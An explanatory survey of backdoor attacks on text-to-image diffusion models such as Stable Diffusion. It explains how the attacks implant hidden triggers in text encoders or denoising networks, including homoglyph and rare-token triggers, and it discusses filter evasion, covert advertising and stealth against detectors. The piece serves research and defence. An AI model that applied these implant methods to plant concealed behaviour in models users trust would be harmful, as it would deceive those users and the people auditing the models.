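# Backdoors in image generators: why replacing the requested content gives them away, and attacks that keep it

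## How a prompt becomes a picture, and where a backdoor can be noticed

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in such a model that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, which is usually a word or a single character. The model draws what the user asked for unless the trigger is present, in which case it draws the target, meaning whatever the attacker wanted the picture to show. Researchers have published backdoor attacks on image generators since 2022, most of them against Stable Diffusion, a model released in August of that year whose weights anyone can download.

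Early attacks replaced what the user asked for. In one example from 2022, a prompt about boats on a lake produced a picture of the singer Rick Astley. Some later attacks keep the requested content and add the attacker's object beside it. Whether this hides the backdoor depends on how these models build a picture and on who looks at the result.

### From text to picture

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, an image autoencoder and a denoising network (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*). The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). This encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with their captions.

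The autoencoder saves computing power. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the diffusion process from pixels to a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. One of the settings they tested shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 cells square. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

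In training, the denoising network receives the grid of a real picture with random noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. Its error is ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where ε is the true noise, ε_θ the network's prediction, z_t the noisy grid at step t, and c the prompt's vectors. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing some of the predicted noise at each step until a clean grid remains.

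Each step uses two predictions, one with the prompt, ε_θ(c), and one with an empty prompt, ε_θ(∅), and scales up the difference between them. Zhai and colleagues give the rule as ε_θ(∅) + s·(ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅)), with s at least 1. A larger s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but it also amplifies the effect of anything an attacker has hidden in c.

The prompt enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

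softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Q (the queries) holds one vector for each region of the unfinished picture. K (the keys) and V (the values) each hold one vector for each token of the prompt. The network computes Q from the current state of the picture, and K and V from the text encoder's output, in each case multiplying by a matrix learned in training. QKᵀ is a table with a row for every region and a column for every token, and each entry measures how well that region's query matches that token's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the entries from growing with d. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V gives each region a weighted average of the tokens' values.

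For the prompt "a dog on a bench", a region where a dog is taking shape may give most of its attention to "dog" and little to "bench", while a region lower down does the opposite. The column for "dog", laid out in the shape of the picture, is that word's cross-attention map, a grid showing how strongly each part of the picture draws on the word. Because the attention shares in a row add up to one, a larger share for one word leaves less for the others, which becomes a problem when a picture has to contain two objects.

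K and V both come from the text encoder, so an attacker who alters only the encoder changes what every region of the picture receives. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes an attack of this kind. Zhai and colleagues altered the denoising network instead, arguing that an attack on the encoder leaves the diffusion process untouched and has limited power over the picture. This understates that power, since altering the encoder alone was enough to turn the boats into Rick Astley.

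Newer models use different parts but work in the same general way. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders and uses a transformer for denoising instead of the older U-Net. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 by training add-on weights amounting to fewer than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters. The number of encoders they had to tamper with depended on the target. Extra encoders evidently don't protect a model by themselves, but Chen and colleagues point out that most earlier work on encoder attacks used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only one.

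### How a backdoored model reaches its users

Most users can't afford to train a large image generator from scratch, so they use a model someone else trained. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) considers a user who relies on a third party for a trained diffusion model and an attacker who supplies it. The paper argues that this scenario is practical because third-party variants of Stable Diffusion already circulate in large numbers. A variant can carry a backdoor even if the original is clean, since an attacker only needs to train a clean copy a little further and upload it. In *BadBlocks* (2025), the attacker uploads the backdoored model to a public hub such as Hugging Face and falsely claims that it is harmless. Zhai and colleagues also consider outsourcing, where the victim pays an outside organisation or uses an untrustworthy cloud platform to train the model.

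The papers differ considerably in how much control they assume the attacker has. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, the attacker tampers only with the text encoder, knows nothing about the system that will use it, and distributes it through a look-alike web address or a malicious code repository. Users tend to plug in such an encoder without training it further, so the backdoor does not have to survive more training. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) assumes the attacker controls the whole training procedure, but its method needs only a handful of pictures and minutes of work. The method misuses personalization tools, which people use to teach a model to draw a specific subject, such as their own dog.

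Whatever the route, the attacker has two aims. The model must perform as well as a clean one on ordinary prompts, which *VillanDiffusion* (2023) calls high utility, and it must reliably produce the target on triggered prompts, which the paper calls high specificity. Backdoors also have harmless uses. Struppek and colleagues suggest using them to make an encoder forget phrases tied to nudity or violence, and Zhai and colleagues suggest using them to watermark a model its owner wants to protect.

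Researchers studied backdoors in image classifiers before they turned to generators. A classifier takes a picture and returns a label. A coloured pattern in the corner of the picture might make a backdoored classifier return the same label every time, and in face recognition such a pattern can make the system identify a face as any person the attacker chose. The result is one wrong label, and nobody can tell that it is wrong without checking the input.

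A generator returns a picture, and someone usually looks at it. Zhai and colleagues stress that a picture gives an attacker much more to tamper with: a patch of pixels, an object, or the style of the whole. It also helps the viewer, because anyone who knows the prompt can compare the two.

### Four places to notice an attack

An attack can leave traces in the prompt, in the training data, inside the model or in the picture. Papers call an attack "stealthy" if it hides its traces in any one of these places, which makes their claims hard to compare.

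An attacker can easily alter a prompt without a reader noticing. Struppek and colleagues used homoglyphs, letters from another alphabet that look just like Latin ones but have different character codes. A person cannot see the swap, but a program can detect it by checking the codes. Whole words can also be triggers, and *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detection, includes some that fit naturally into a prompt.

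A backdoor can be noticed in the training data only if somebody inspects them, and a user who downloads a finished model may never see them. Cruder attacks pair pictures with captions that do not fit. The attack in *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the captions matched to their images, which hides the tampering in the data but does not affect how odd a triggered picture looks.

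Detectors that examine a model's internal state need access to its weights. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) measured how much each token of a prompt changes the state of the network's neurons. In four backdoored models, the trigger stood out from the other tokens in the early steps of generation. It stood out less in the attack by Zhai and colleagues and in EvilEdit, both of which can replace one object without changing the rest of the scene. Attacks that change less of the picture may also disturb less of the network, but four models are too few to establish this.

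Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, object that detectors of this sort each look for one abnormal pattern, which the next attack may not produce. They trained a small model, using only harmless prompts, to predict how the attention, the latent grid and the predicted noise should change from one step to the next. Their detector flags a prompt when the actual changes differ too much from the prediction. They assume that the defender has full access to the weights, has a limited set of harmless prompts, and does not know the trigger. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) makes the same assumptions.

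Checking the picture requires no access to the model. Someone who uses a generator through a website has only the prompt and the picture as evidence. Output stealth is how hard it is to tell from the picture that a backdoor was active. A coexistence attack, which keeps the requested objects and adds the attacker's, is designed to improve only this kind of stealth. Such an attack could produce a plausible picture and still be detectable in the model's neurons.

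### Who looks at the picture

*Semantic-Preserving Multi-Object Coexistence* (2026), which introduced a coexistence attack named MultiAttack, calls the loss of the requested object "a glaring anomaly" that people and automatic detectors easily catch. The loss is a problem for the attacker only if someone else sees the picture.

Sometimes the attacker is the only person who sees the picture. Zhai and colleagues mention an attacker who wants to get around a pornography filter by typing a prompt that reads as innocent text but contains the trigger, so that the model produces the forbidden picture. Because this attacker wants that picture, keeping the requested object in the scene would gain nothing.

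A backdoor can also affect an unwitting user if the trigger gets into that user's prompt. Struppek and colleagues propose a malicious prompt tool that inserts the trigger, modelled on real services that suggest other words to improve a prompt. Chen and colleagues add that users often copy prompts from untrusted sources. The attack by Huang and colleagues can use a pair of ordinary words as its trigger, so a user might type it by accident. Their attacker, though, wants to shock people with political or sexual content, so the picture does not need to go unnoticed.

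The case for output stealth is much stronger in *BAGM* (2023), where the attacker wants to sway how users feel about a product. In its example, a hypothetical marketing agency pays a service provider to embed marketing material in the pictures the provider's model generates. Such an advertisement works only if the user looks at the picture and accepts it.

A third party who receives a picture without its prompt cannot tell that a requested object is missing. If the user asked for a dog and the model produced a cat, this viewer just sees a picture of a cat. Replacement is already well hidden from such viewers, so keeping the requested object and adding another helps the attacker only if the combined scene looks less strange than the replacement would have. By contrast, an operator who runs a downloaded model as a service can log each prompt and automatically compare it with the picture. Anyone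 who collects generated images with their prompts to train another model can do the same. According to the MultiAttack paper, the damage could spread through such training.

Some versions of MultiAttack fit these cases better than others. One version uses a rare, meaningless token as its trigger. The paper reports that this token appeared in none of 10,000 ordinary image descriptions, and concludes that ordinary users will not type it. This makes accidental discovery less likely, but it also means that an unwitting user has to get the trigger from somewhere. The paper's threat model has unsuspecting users download the model, but does not explain how the trigger gets into their prompts. A doctored prompt tool would explain it, though a user might well delete a meaningless token. The explanation is more convincing for the version that uses homoglyphs, which look like ordinary letters.

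### What the usual numbers measure

Three measurements recur in these papers. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of pictures. A network reduces every picture to a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets lie in their average features μ and in the way those features vary together, Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means the generated pictures are closer to the real photographs. Suppose a researcher gives a clean model and a backdoored one the captions of 10,000 photographs, then compares each model's pictures with those photographs. If the two FID values are nearly equal, the backdoor has not damaged the model's normal output. Because the captions contain no trigger, this test doesn't show what a triggered picture looks like.

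The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. A picture of a dog on a bench scores higher against "a dog on a bench" than against "a bowl of soup". Researchers use the score on clean prompts to check that the model's pictures still match them, and on triggered prompts to measure how closely the picture matches the attacker's target. Because the score rates the picture as a whole, it doesn't show which object is missing or extra.

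The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures in which a detector finds the target. Struppek and colleagues doubted that such a rate suits generators, whose behaviour they thought had "a more qualitative character" than a classifier's, and they began by measuring how the text vectors shifted. The ASR also depends only on whether the detector finds the target. If the prompt asks for a dog and the target is a banana, a banana that replaces the dog and a banana next to the dog both count as successes. The MultiAttack paper therefore adds a visual stealth score, which counts only pictures that contain both objects.

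## Triggers that replace the whole picture (2022 to 2023)

The first backdoors in diffusion models gave the attacker control of the whole picture. The earliest, the target-prompt attack by Struppek and colleagues, makes the text encoder encode a triggered prompt as an entirely different prompt. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff followed within a few months and put the trigger in the random noise from which generation starts. VillanDiffusion then extended that method to triggers in prompts. The researchers checked that their models still behaved normally without the trigger, but they did not try to make triggered pictures look normal.

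### Triggers in the starting noise

BadDiffusion (from *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*) and TrojDiff target unconditional models, which take no prompt. Such a model learns from one collection of pictures, such as photographs of faces, and turns random noise into a new picture of the same kind. The noise is its only input, so the attacker has to put the trigger there. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on diffusion models, counts both among the first attacks on unconditional models.

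Ordinary training teaches a diffusion model the route back from noise to a picture. BadDiffusion adds another route, which runs from the attacker's target picture to noise with the trigger showing through it. At step t the mixture on this route is

x′_t = √ᾱ_t · x′₀ + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x′₀ is the target, r a picture with the trigger stamped on it, and ε random noise. The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows, so the target fades out while the trigger fades in. The network learns to travel both routes backwards. From plain noise it arrives at a new face, and from noise that contains the trigger it arrives at the target. In one experiment the trigger was a pair of glasses and the target was one particular picture of a cat.

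The team judged the attack by the FID of pictures made without the trigger and the mean squared error (MSE) between triggered pictures and the target. The MSE is the average squared difference between their pixels, so an exact copy scores zero. In the experiment with the cat, the backdoored models had an FID between 7.25 and 7.51, slightly better than the clean model's 8.43. The MSE fell from 0.385 in the clean model to about 0.00002 in the most heavily altered one.

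The team also claims that the smallest share of altered training data it tried was enough in most settings, but its results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, don't support this well. At that share, the average error was between 30% and 68% of the clean model's, which suggests that many triggered runs missed the target. With four times as much altered data, the error fell below 1% of the clean model's in all ten combinations of trigger and target.

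*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) gave the attacker a wider choice of targets. A triggered model could produce new pictures from a class in its training data, such as horses, or from a class outside it, such as handwritten eights. It could also return a single preset picture of Mickey Mouse. The trigger was either a whole picture blended into the noise or a small white square in one corner. According to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), TrojDiff also adds the trigger on a separate schedule, whereas BadDiffusion reuses the model's noise schedule.

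With the blended trigger, a classifier recognised 90.1% of the triggered CIFAR-10 pictures as horses, about the same as its 90.0% on real photographs of horses. With the white square, the rate was 79.3%. For handwritten eights, it was above 99% with either trigger. Chen and colleagues also compared the backdoored models' image quality without the trigger to that of a clean model given similar extra training, which is a fair way to isolate the backdoor's effect. The clean model had an FID of 4.60, and the backdoored models ranged from 4.59 to 4.81.

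The trigger sometimes showed up in the finished picture. If the attacker blended it in too strongly, traces remained, and a pure white square with no noise could leave a grey patch in the corner. Chen and colleagues explain that the network needs some randomness at every pixel to produce varied pictures. They treated the marks as defects because the output matched the target less closely.

An ordinary user would almost never set off either attack by accident, because normal software draws the starting noise at random. Chen and colleagues assume that the user generates pictures in the usual way, unaware that the attacker can activate the backdoor. The attacker therefore needs control over the starting noise, for instance by running the model himself. Inpainting, in which a model repairs a damaged picture, is an exception because the user supplies the picture, and BadDiffusion returned its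 target when that picture contained the trigger.

### From noise to captions

*VillanDiffusion*, by the same three researchers as BadDiffusion, first fixed a weakness in the earlier attack. A diffusion model needs a sampler, the procedure that runs the network step by step. The original sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, while many faster ones add none. BadDiffusion's training included a correction for the trigger that was the right size only for samplers that add noise. *VillanDiffusion* showed that the others need a correction twice as large.

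This also weakened an early defence. The BadDiffusion team had found by accident that clipping the half-finished picture to the valid range of pixel values at every step could disable the backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 test, clipping raised the MSE from about 0.00001 to 0.11 and barely changed the FID. With most of the faster samplers, however, clipping damaged normal pictures and usually left the backdoor working.

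For text-to-image models, the trigger goes in the caption, so the attack needs no special noise. The team trained Stable Diffusion on captioned pictures and left the text encoder unchanged. The training objective is a weighted sum of two errors. The first is the ordinary denoising error on a normal picture with its normal caption, which keeps the model's behaviour on clean prompts close to what it was. The second is the same error on the target picture with a triggered caption, which ties the trigger to the target. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff balance the same two aims, but with triggered noise instead of triggered captions.

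The loss term that ties the trigger to the target pairs different captions with the same picture. The network therefore minimises this term by ignoring everything in the caption except the trigger. The objective doesn't penalise it for leaving out the cat, the sofa or anything else the caption mentions.

The ten triggers that the team tried did not work equally well. The researchers measured how much each trigger changed the encoder's output by computing the cosine similarity between a caption's vectors with and without the trigger. When the vectors were nearly identical, the network could not distinguish triggered captions from clean ones and produced the target about equally often for both. One trigger changed the vectors noticeably in captions for celebrity faces but not in captions for Pokémon pictures, and it worked well only on the faces. A trigger that barely changes the encoder's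 output therefore exposes the backdoor, because the target also appears for clean prompts, which the researchers most wanted to avoid.

### Making the encoder read a different prompt

Struppek and colleagues left the denoising network alone and retrained only the text encoder. They began with two identical copies. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to give any triggered prompt the same vectors that the teacher gives the attacker's target description. On clean prompts the student had to keep matching the teacher. Written out, the quantity to minimise is

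L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

L_utility is the average distance between the student's and teacher's vectors for clean prompts. L_backdoor is the average distance between the student's vectors for triggered prompts and the teacher's vectors for the target description, and β sets the balance between the two losses. *VillanDiffusion* has the same two aims but applies them to pictures instead of text vectors. Here too, the original words of a triggered prompt have no effect on the output the student is trained to match.

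The trigger overrides the whole prompt. The denoising network works normally, but the encoder passes it a different request. Struppek and colleagues also tested this outside image generation. They put 32 backdoors into one encoder and connected it to an image search engine. They entered the same query 32 times, changing only the trigger character, and the engine returned pictures close to the 32 target descriptions.

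To measure success they used a z-score, which compares how similar the vectors of two different prompts are with the trigger and without it:

z = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / σ²_clean

Here μ is the average similarity over pairs of prompts, and σ² is the variance of that similarity for clean prompts. The score rises as triggered prompts become more alike. The team also used the CLIP score to check that triggered pictures matched the target description. Neither score measures whether the picture keeps what the user asked for.

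A single trigger character sometimes left elements of the original prompt in the picture, and the attacker then had to replace more than one character to remove "any trace of the clean prompt". The researchers list this among their attack's failure cases, whereas a coexistence attack would need the requested content to survive.

They checked normal behaviour more strictly. They compared the clean and altered encoders' vectors on clean prompts, computed FID on 10,000 captions, and tested how well CLIP could still classify photographs using the altered encoder. Accuracy was 69.82% with the unaltered encoder and fell only slightly even with many backdoors in place. "Stealth" in these early papers meant passing tests of this kind. *VillanDiffusion* describes a user who downloads a model, measures its quality on clean inputs, and accepts it if the result is good enough. This user never sees a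 triggered picture during testing because all the inputs are clean.

### Three prompts, one result

Suppose an attacker chooses a lighthouse at night as the target, and three users type unrelated prompts.

| Prompt | Without the trigger | With the trigger, fixed-image attack | With the trigger, whole-prompt override |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat on a sofa | a cat on a sofa | the preset lighthouse picture | a lighthouse at night |
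| a bus in the rain | a bus in the rain | the same picture | a different lighthouse at night |
| a bowl of soup | a bowl of soup | the same picture | another lighthouse at night |

Under the fixed-image attack, the word "cat" still reaches the denoising network because the encoder is intact. But the network has learned to produce the same picture whenever the caption contains the trigger, so neither the word nor the starting noise changes the result much.

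Under the override, the encoder turns all three triggered prompts into nearly the same vectors, those for a lighthouse at night. Cross-attention computes its keys and values from these vectors, so no region of the picture can draw on a representation of a cat. The starting noise still varies, so each user gets a different lighthouse.

Both attacks leave two visible signs. First, the picture contradicts the request. Anyone with the prompt and a single picture can notice this without knowing anything about backdoors, and a program can test for it by measuring the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the picture. Second, unrelated triggered prompts give the same result. An observer needs the results of at least two such prompts to notice this, but doesn't have to understand the prompts. UFID, a later detector, measures how similar the results are.

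Sameness is harder to spot under the override than under the fixed-image attack. Three identical files are obviously suspicious, but three different pictures of lighthouses could all have been requested, and an observer would need the prompts to tell. The class targets in TrojDiff allow similar variety, since the output can be any image of a horse. Apart from these differences in degree, the attacks that scored best were also the easiest to notice. MSE is lowest when every triggered picture is an exact copy of the target, and the z-score is highest when all triggered prompts have become interchangeable.

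### Where replacement was good enough

Neither sign matters to an attacker who types the trigger himself, such as the one getting around a pornography filter. *VillanDiffusion* mentions an attacker who uses a backdoored model to produce biased datasets in bulk, which could then distort other models trained on them. Replacing the whole picture could work for this attacker too, especially if he can choose a class or a description and get varied pictures. A fixed image would be of little use, because a dataset with thousands of copies of one picture would be easy to notice.

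Replacing the whole picture also suits an owner who uses the backdoor as a watermark, a use that *VillanDiffusion* mentions in passing. The owner adds the secret trigger to a prompt, runs it on a suspected copy of the model, and looks for the preset picture. If that picture is a particular lighthouse and the rest of the prompt is "a cat on a sofa", a clean model would almost never produce it, so its appearance is strong evidence of copying. A cat with a lighthouse in the background would be weaker evidence. The watermark would still have to survive any further training by whoever copied the model.

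Replacing the whole picture also doesn't hinder an attacker who wants to shock people. Struppek and colleagues warn that a single violent or explicit picture can be enough to distress a user.

Replacement works less well when the attack needs the user to accept the picture. If a malicious prompt tool slips a look-alike character into "a cat on a sofa" and the model draws a lighthouse, the user will see at once that the picture is wrong. They will probably throw it away, which defeats any attack that needs the picture to be used, such as hidden advertising. The user may still not discover the backdoor. Someone who retypes the prompt by hand unknowingly removes the hidden character, gets a cat, and may assume the lighthouse was a glitch.

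## Triggers that change only part of the picture (2023 to 2024)

Researchers soon moved from attacks that replace the whole picture to narrower ones that change one element and leave the rest as the user described it. The main difference is that a whole-prompt override always uses the same preset description as its target, while most narrower attacks build the target from the user's own prompt with one detail changed. Training on such targets implants the backdoor and also teaches the model to keep everything else.

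### Changing one word of the prompt

Struppek and colleagues described such an attack, which they call the target attribute attack, in the same 2022 paper as their override. It uses the same student and teacher encoders, but the teacher now encodes the user's prompt with one word replaced by the attacker's attribute. The student must produce the same vectors when the original word contains the trigger. For example, if the prompt is "a cat on a sofa, photo" and the trigger is in "photo", the teacher might encode "a cat on a sofa, watercolour". The cat and the sofa are part of the target, so losing them increases the student's error.

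In the paper's examples, the trigger made pictures black-and-white without changing their content, or attached extra attributes to the word "male". The paper warns that an attacker could introduce subtle biases this way. Four years before MultiAttack, it also mentioned that an attribute backdoor could add objects to a picture, but it didn't measure how often an added object appears next to the requested ones.

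The evidence for this attack consists mostly of sample pictures. The team did not compute the z-score for it, because an attribute backdoor should not make all triggered prompts alike. The other measures hardly changed as the team put as many as 32 attribute backdoors into one encoder, whereas the override became less effective as the number of backdoors grew. The attack sometimes failed to change much about the appearance of subjects with a distinctive look, such as celebrities.

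### A patch, an object or a style

In 2023 Zhai and colleagues attacked the denoising network of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and left the text encoder unchanged. Their framework, BadT2I, contains three attacks. One pastes a small preset picture into the corner of the image, one swaps a requested object for another, and one changes the style of the whole image.

The patch attack trains the network on ordinary pictures with the patch pasted in. Each picture keeps its own caption, with the trigger added. The caption still describes everything outside the patch, so the network has to follow it to keep its error low. *VillanDiffusion* paired every triggered caption with the same picture, so its network could ignore the caption. The patch was a landscape, a letter M or a smiling face drawn in lines. It was a quarter of the picture's width and height and always appeared in the upper left.

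The other two attacks use a frozen copy of the clean denoising network as a teacher. To turn dogs into cats, the attacker takes a real picture of a cat, mixes in noise, and gives the result to both networks. The teacher receives the true caption. The network under attack receives the same caption with "cat" changed to "dog" and the trigger added. For a picture of a cat on a sofa, the quantity to minimise is

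‖ε_θ(z_t, t, trigger + "a dog on a sofa") − ε̂(z_t, t, "a cat on a sofa")‖²

where z_t is the noisy picture, ε_θ the prediction of the network under attack, and ε̂ the teacher's prediction. The two captions agree about the sofa, so only the animal changes. The style attack works in the same way, except that the teacher's caption is the user's caption with a style phrase added.

Zhai and colleagues used a teacher for the object swap because they had few suitable pictures, and a network trained directly on those might have memorised them. The teacher can already draw cats in many settings, so the attacked network only has to learn to respond to one request as the teacher responds to another.

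All three attacks also have to protect the model's normal behaviour, the other half of the two-term objective in the earlier attacks. BadT2I does this with a regularization term:

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here c is a clean caption. Both networks receive the same noisy picture and caption, and any difference between their predictions adds to the error. This term compares the network's prediction with the clean model's, whereas *VillanDiffusion* compared it with the true noise. To test the term on the patch attack, the team also trained models without it on a mixture of normal and altered pictures. The models trained with the term had a better FID throughout, and their patches were closer to the attacker's original.

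The table gives the results. The ASR comes from classifiers that the team trained for each kind of target.

| Target | ASR | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 12.97 |
| Patch: landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: smiling face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object: dog to cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object: motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style: black-and-white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
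| Style: watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style: oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

Every FID is within 0.5 of the clean model's, so none of the backdoors made normal pictures much worse. Zhai and colleagues suggest that object swaps had the lowest FIDs because they disturb the model's knowledge least, but the differences are too small to support much explanation. Success rates varied much more. Patches worked far more reliably than the other targets and needed a quarter as many training steps. The team concludes that diffusion models learn pixels faster than meaning.

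The object scores are approximate. They come from a classifier trained on pictures of the requested object and pictures of the replacement, and it was right a little over 90% of the time. It can only choose between those two labels, so it must count a picture with both a dog and a cat as one or the other. An ASR of 65.8% therefore doesn't show how many pictures no longer contained the dog, which is the number needed for a comparison with coexistence attacks.

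Other evidence does suggest that the animal itself changes. The team's cross-attention maps showed that the trigger's attention fell on the corner with the patch in the patch attack and spread over the whole picture in the style attack. In the object attack, it concentrated on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. The cat apparently takes the dog's place, so the scene needs no room for a second animal. A triggered prompt for a puppy also produced a kitten, although the team had not used the word "puppy" in training.

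One model can hold all three backdoors, each with its own trigger. Together, the patch, object and style attacks had success rates of 98.1%, 61.8% and 72.9%, close to what each achieved alone, and the model's FID was 13.49.

The team found that further training on ordinary captioned pictures left the patch backdoor largely working. The backdoor disappeared quickly when the training captions contained the trigger in its usual position, but a defender would have to know both the trigger and the position. A filter that deletes unusual words from prompts cut the ASR from 97.8% to 17.8% at its strictest setting, but it also deleted so much of the normal prompts that the FID rose from 13.00 to 18.86.

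### Giving a phrase another meaning

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, dispensed with training. They edit the matrices that cross-attention uses to compute keys and values from the text encoder's output. For each matrix W they look for an altered version W* that minimises

‖W*·c_trigger − W·c_target‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

where c_trigger and c_target are the encoder's vectors for the trigger and the target. The expression before the plus sign makes the trigger produce the keys and values that the target produced in the clean model. The expression after it keeps the change to the matrix small, and λ sets the balance. Linear algebra gives the best W* directly, so the attacker needs neither pictures nor captions. The edit took one second and changed 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters.

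In one of the paper's examples, the trigger is "stop sign" and the target is a speed limit sign. An image region that attends to "stop sign" receives the values for the speed limit sign instead. The words for the pavement and the passing cars keep roughly the same keys and values as before, so the street scene stays.

If the trigger is a phrase, such as an adjective followed by "cat", the edit could also change the words inside it, and "cat" alone could then set off the backdoor. To prevent this, the paper adds a term that holds each individual word at its old keys and values. Zhai and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a phrase of common words as a trigger, because prompts that contained only part of the phrase also produced the patch. They solved it by including such prompts among the clean ones on which the network had to match the teacher.

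In the main test, the prompt asked for a cat and the target was a zebra. A classifier recognised a zebra in all 1,000 pictures. The FID on clean prompts was 16.29, against 16.16 for the unaltered model. With five backdoors in one model, the ASR was still 99.5%. However, all 1,000 pictures came from a prompt that asked only for a photo of the trigger phrase, so there was no scene for the attack to preserve. The paper uses sample pictures to support its claim that the attack preserves the rest of a scene.

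Wang and colleagues also tested earlier attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and found an ASR of 47.5% for BadT2I, well below the rates the BadT2I paper reported. The gap may be partly because a cat resembles a dog more than it resembles a zebra. The FIDs of the two clean models, 16.16 and 12.97, differ by far more than BadT2I or EvilEdit changed FID in its own paper's tests, so FID values are only comparable within a paper.

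The personalization attack by Huang and colleagues uses a different method to give a phrase another meaning. In its best-known example, "a photo of a beautiful car on a road" produces a dog on a road. The words "beautiful" and "car" keep their normal meanings when used separately. The dog is a particular Chow Chow, shown in a few pictures that the attacker supplied. An attacker would need this precision to insert a specific politician rather than just any person.

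Personalization tools teach a model a new subject in one of two ways, and the attack works much better with the one called Textual Inversion. It adds a new entry to the text encoder's vocabulary and ties it to the subject, so existing words keep their meanings. The attack succeeded in 99.3% of cases, and pictures for clean prompts were about as good as before. Huang and colleagues compare this with 69.4% for BadT2I, but that figure equals the average of the two object swaps in the table above, so the comparison involves different objects and a different classifier.

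DreamBooth, the other tool, retrains the denoising network using words already in the model's vocabulary. The attacker's phrase must then stand for both a car, as it did before, and the dog. According to the paper, the model will therefore sometimes draw the car and sometimes the dog. In its tests the ASR ranged from 44% to 100%, depending on the objects. The attack also badly damaged normal behaviour. CLIP recognised a fridge in 94% of the clean model's pictures of fridges, but in only 6% on average for the backdoored models. *EvilEdit* retests the personalization attack and reports an ASR of 69.8%. It lists the whole denoising network as altered, so the retest probably used DreamBooth and provides little evidence about the stronger version.

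Even with Textual Inversion, the replacement could affect other requests. When the trigger was a single made-up word tied to a particular drinks can, combining it with "car" produced cars with the can's surface pattern. One reason the paper gives for preferring two-word phrases is that such a picture might reveal the attack.

### How many encoders an attacker needs

In a model with several text encoders, the attacker also has to choose which to alter. In March 2026 Chen and colleagues trained each of Stable Diffusion 3's three encoders separately with the student-teacher method from *Rickrolling the Artist*, then generated pictures with every combination of clean and altered encoders. Their backdoors targeted a whole prompt, an object, a style or an action. For the action, the prompt described one subject pointing at another, and the backdoor replaced the pointing with physical contact.

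Replacing an object required altering only the larger of the two CLIP encoders. This gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 100% across targets that included replacing a dog with a cat or a cup. Adding a style required altering both CLIP encoders and also succeeded almost every time. An override required altering all three encoders. Its ASR was 70% with only the CLIP encoders altered and about 98% when the third, a large language model named T5-XXL, was altered too.

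A plausible reason is that an unaltered encoder still passes on the original request. An override has to suppress that request completely, while an object swap can leave most of it alone. Smaller changes aren't always easier, though. The action attack succeeded in only 76% of cases with both CLIP encoders altered, and altering the third encoder didn't help. Chen and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of subjects in a scene depends partly on the text vectors and partly on how the denoising network composes the picture. An attacker trying to add an object to the requested ones might run into the same limit, but the study didn't test this.

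The results come from small sets of prompts. The team used 50 captions to test the override and the style attack, and wrote prompts for the other two with ChatGPT's help. To judge overrides and actions, they had a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about each picture. The finding about objects has some independent support. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 attack that turned a dog into a cat in FLUX by altering one of the model's two text encoders.

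### What a user would notice

The BackdoorDM benchmark sorts the targets of these attacks into four types: a fixed image, a patch, an object replacement and an added style. None of the four adds an object next to the requested ones. The patch attack comes closest because it adds the attacker's content and keeps the rest of the picture, including every object the user asked for.

The patch is still easy to see. It is a hard-edged square in the same corner whatever the scene, and its content doesn't match the light or perspective around it, so it looks odd even to a viewer who hasn't seen the prompt. Someone might mistake a single example for a watermark, but the same landscape in the corner of several unrelated pictures would be hard to explain. Keeping the requested content therefore doesn't hide an attack if the addition doesn't belong in the scene.

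An object replacement has the opposite weakness. The picture can look entirely natural, but someone who typed "dog" and got a cat knows at once that it is wrong. They may still take it for an ordinary error, especially if the replacement is close to the request. Someone who asks for a motorbike and gets a bicycle might do so, since image generators make such mistakes without any backdoor and many people call both vehicles bikes. That explanation would not be plausible if a Chow Chow replaced a car. Researchers disagree about how easily a program can detect object replacements.

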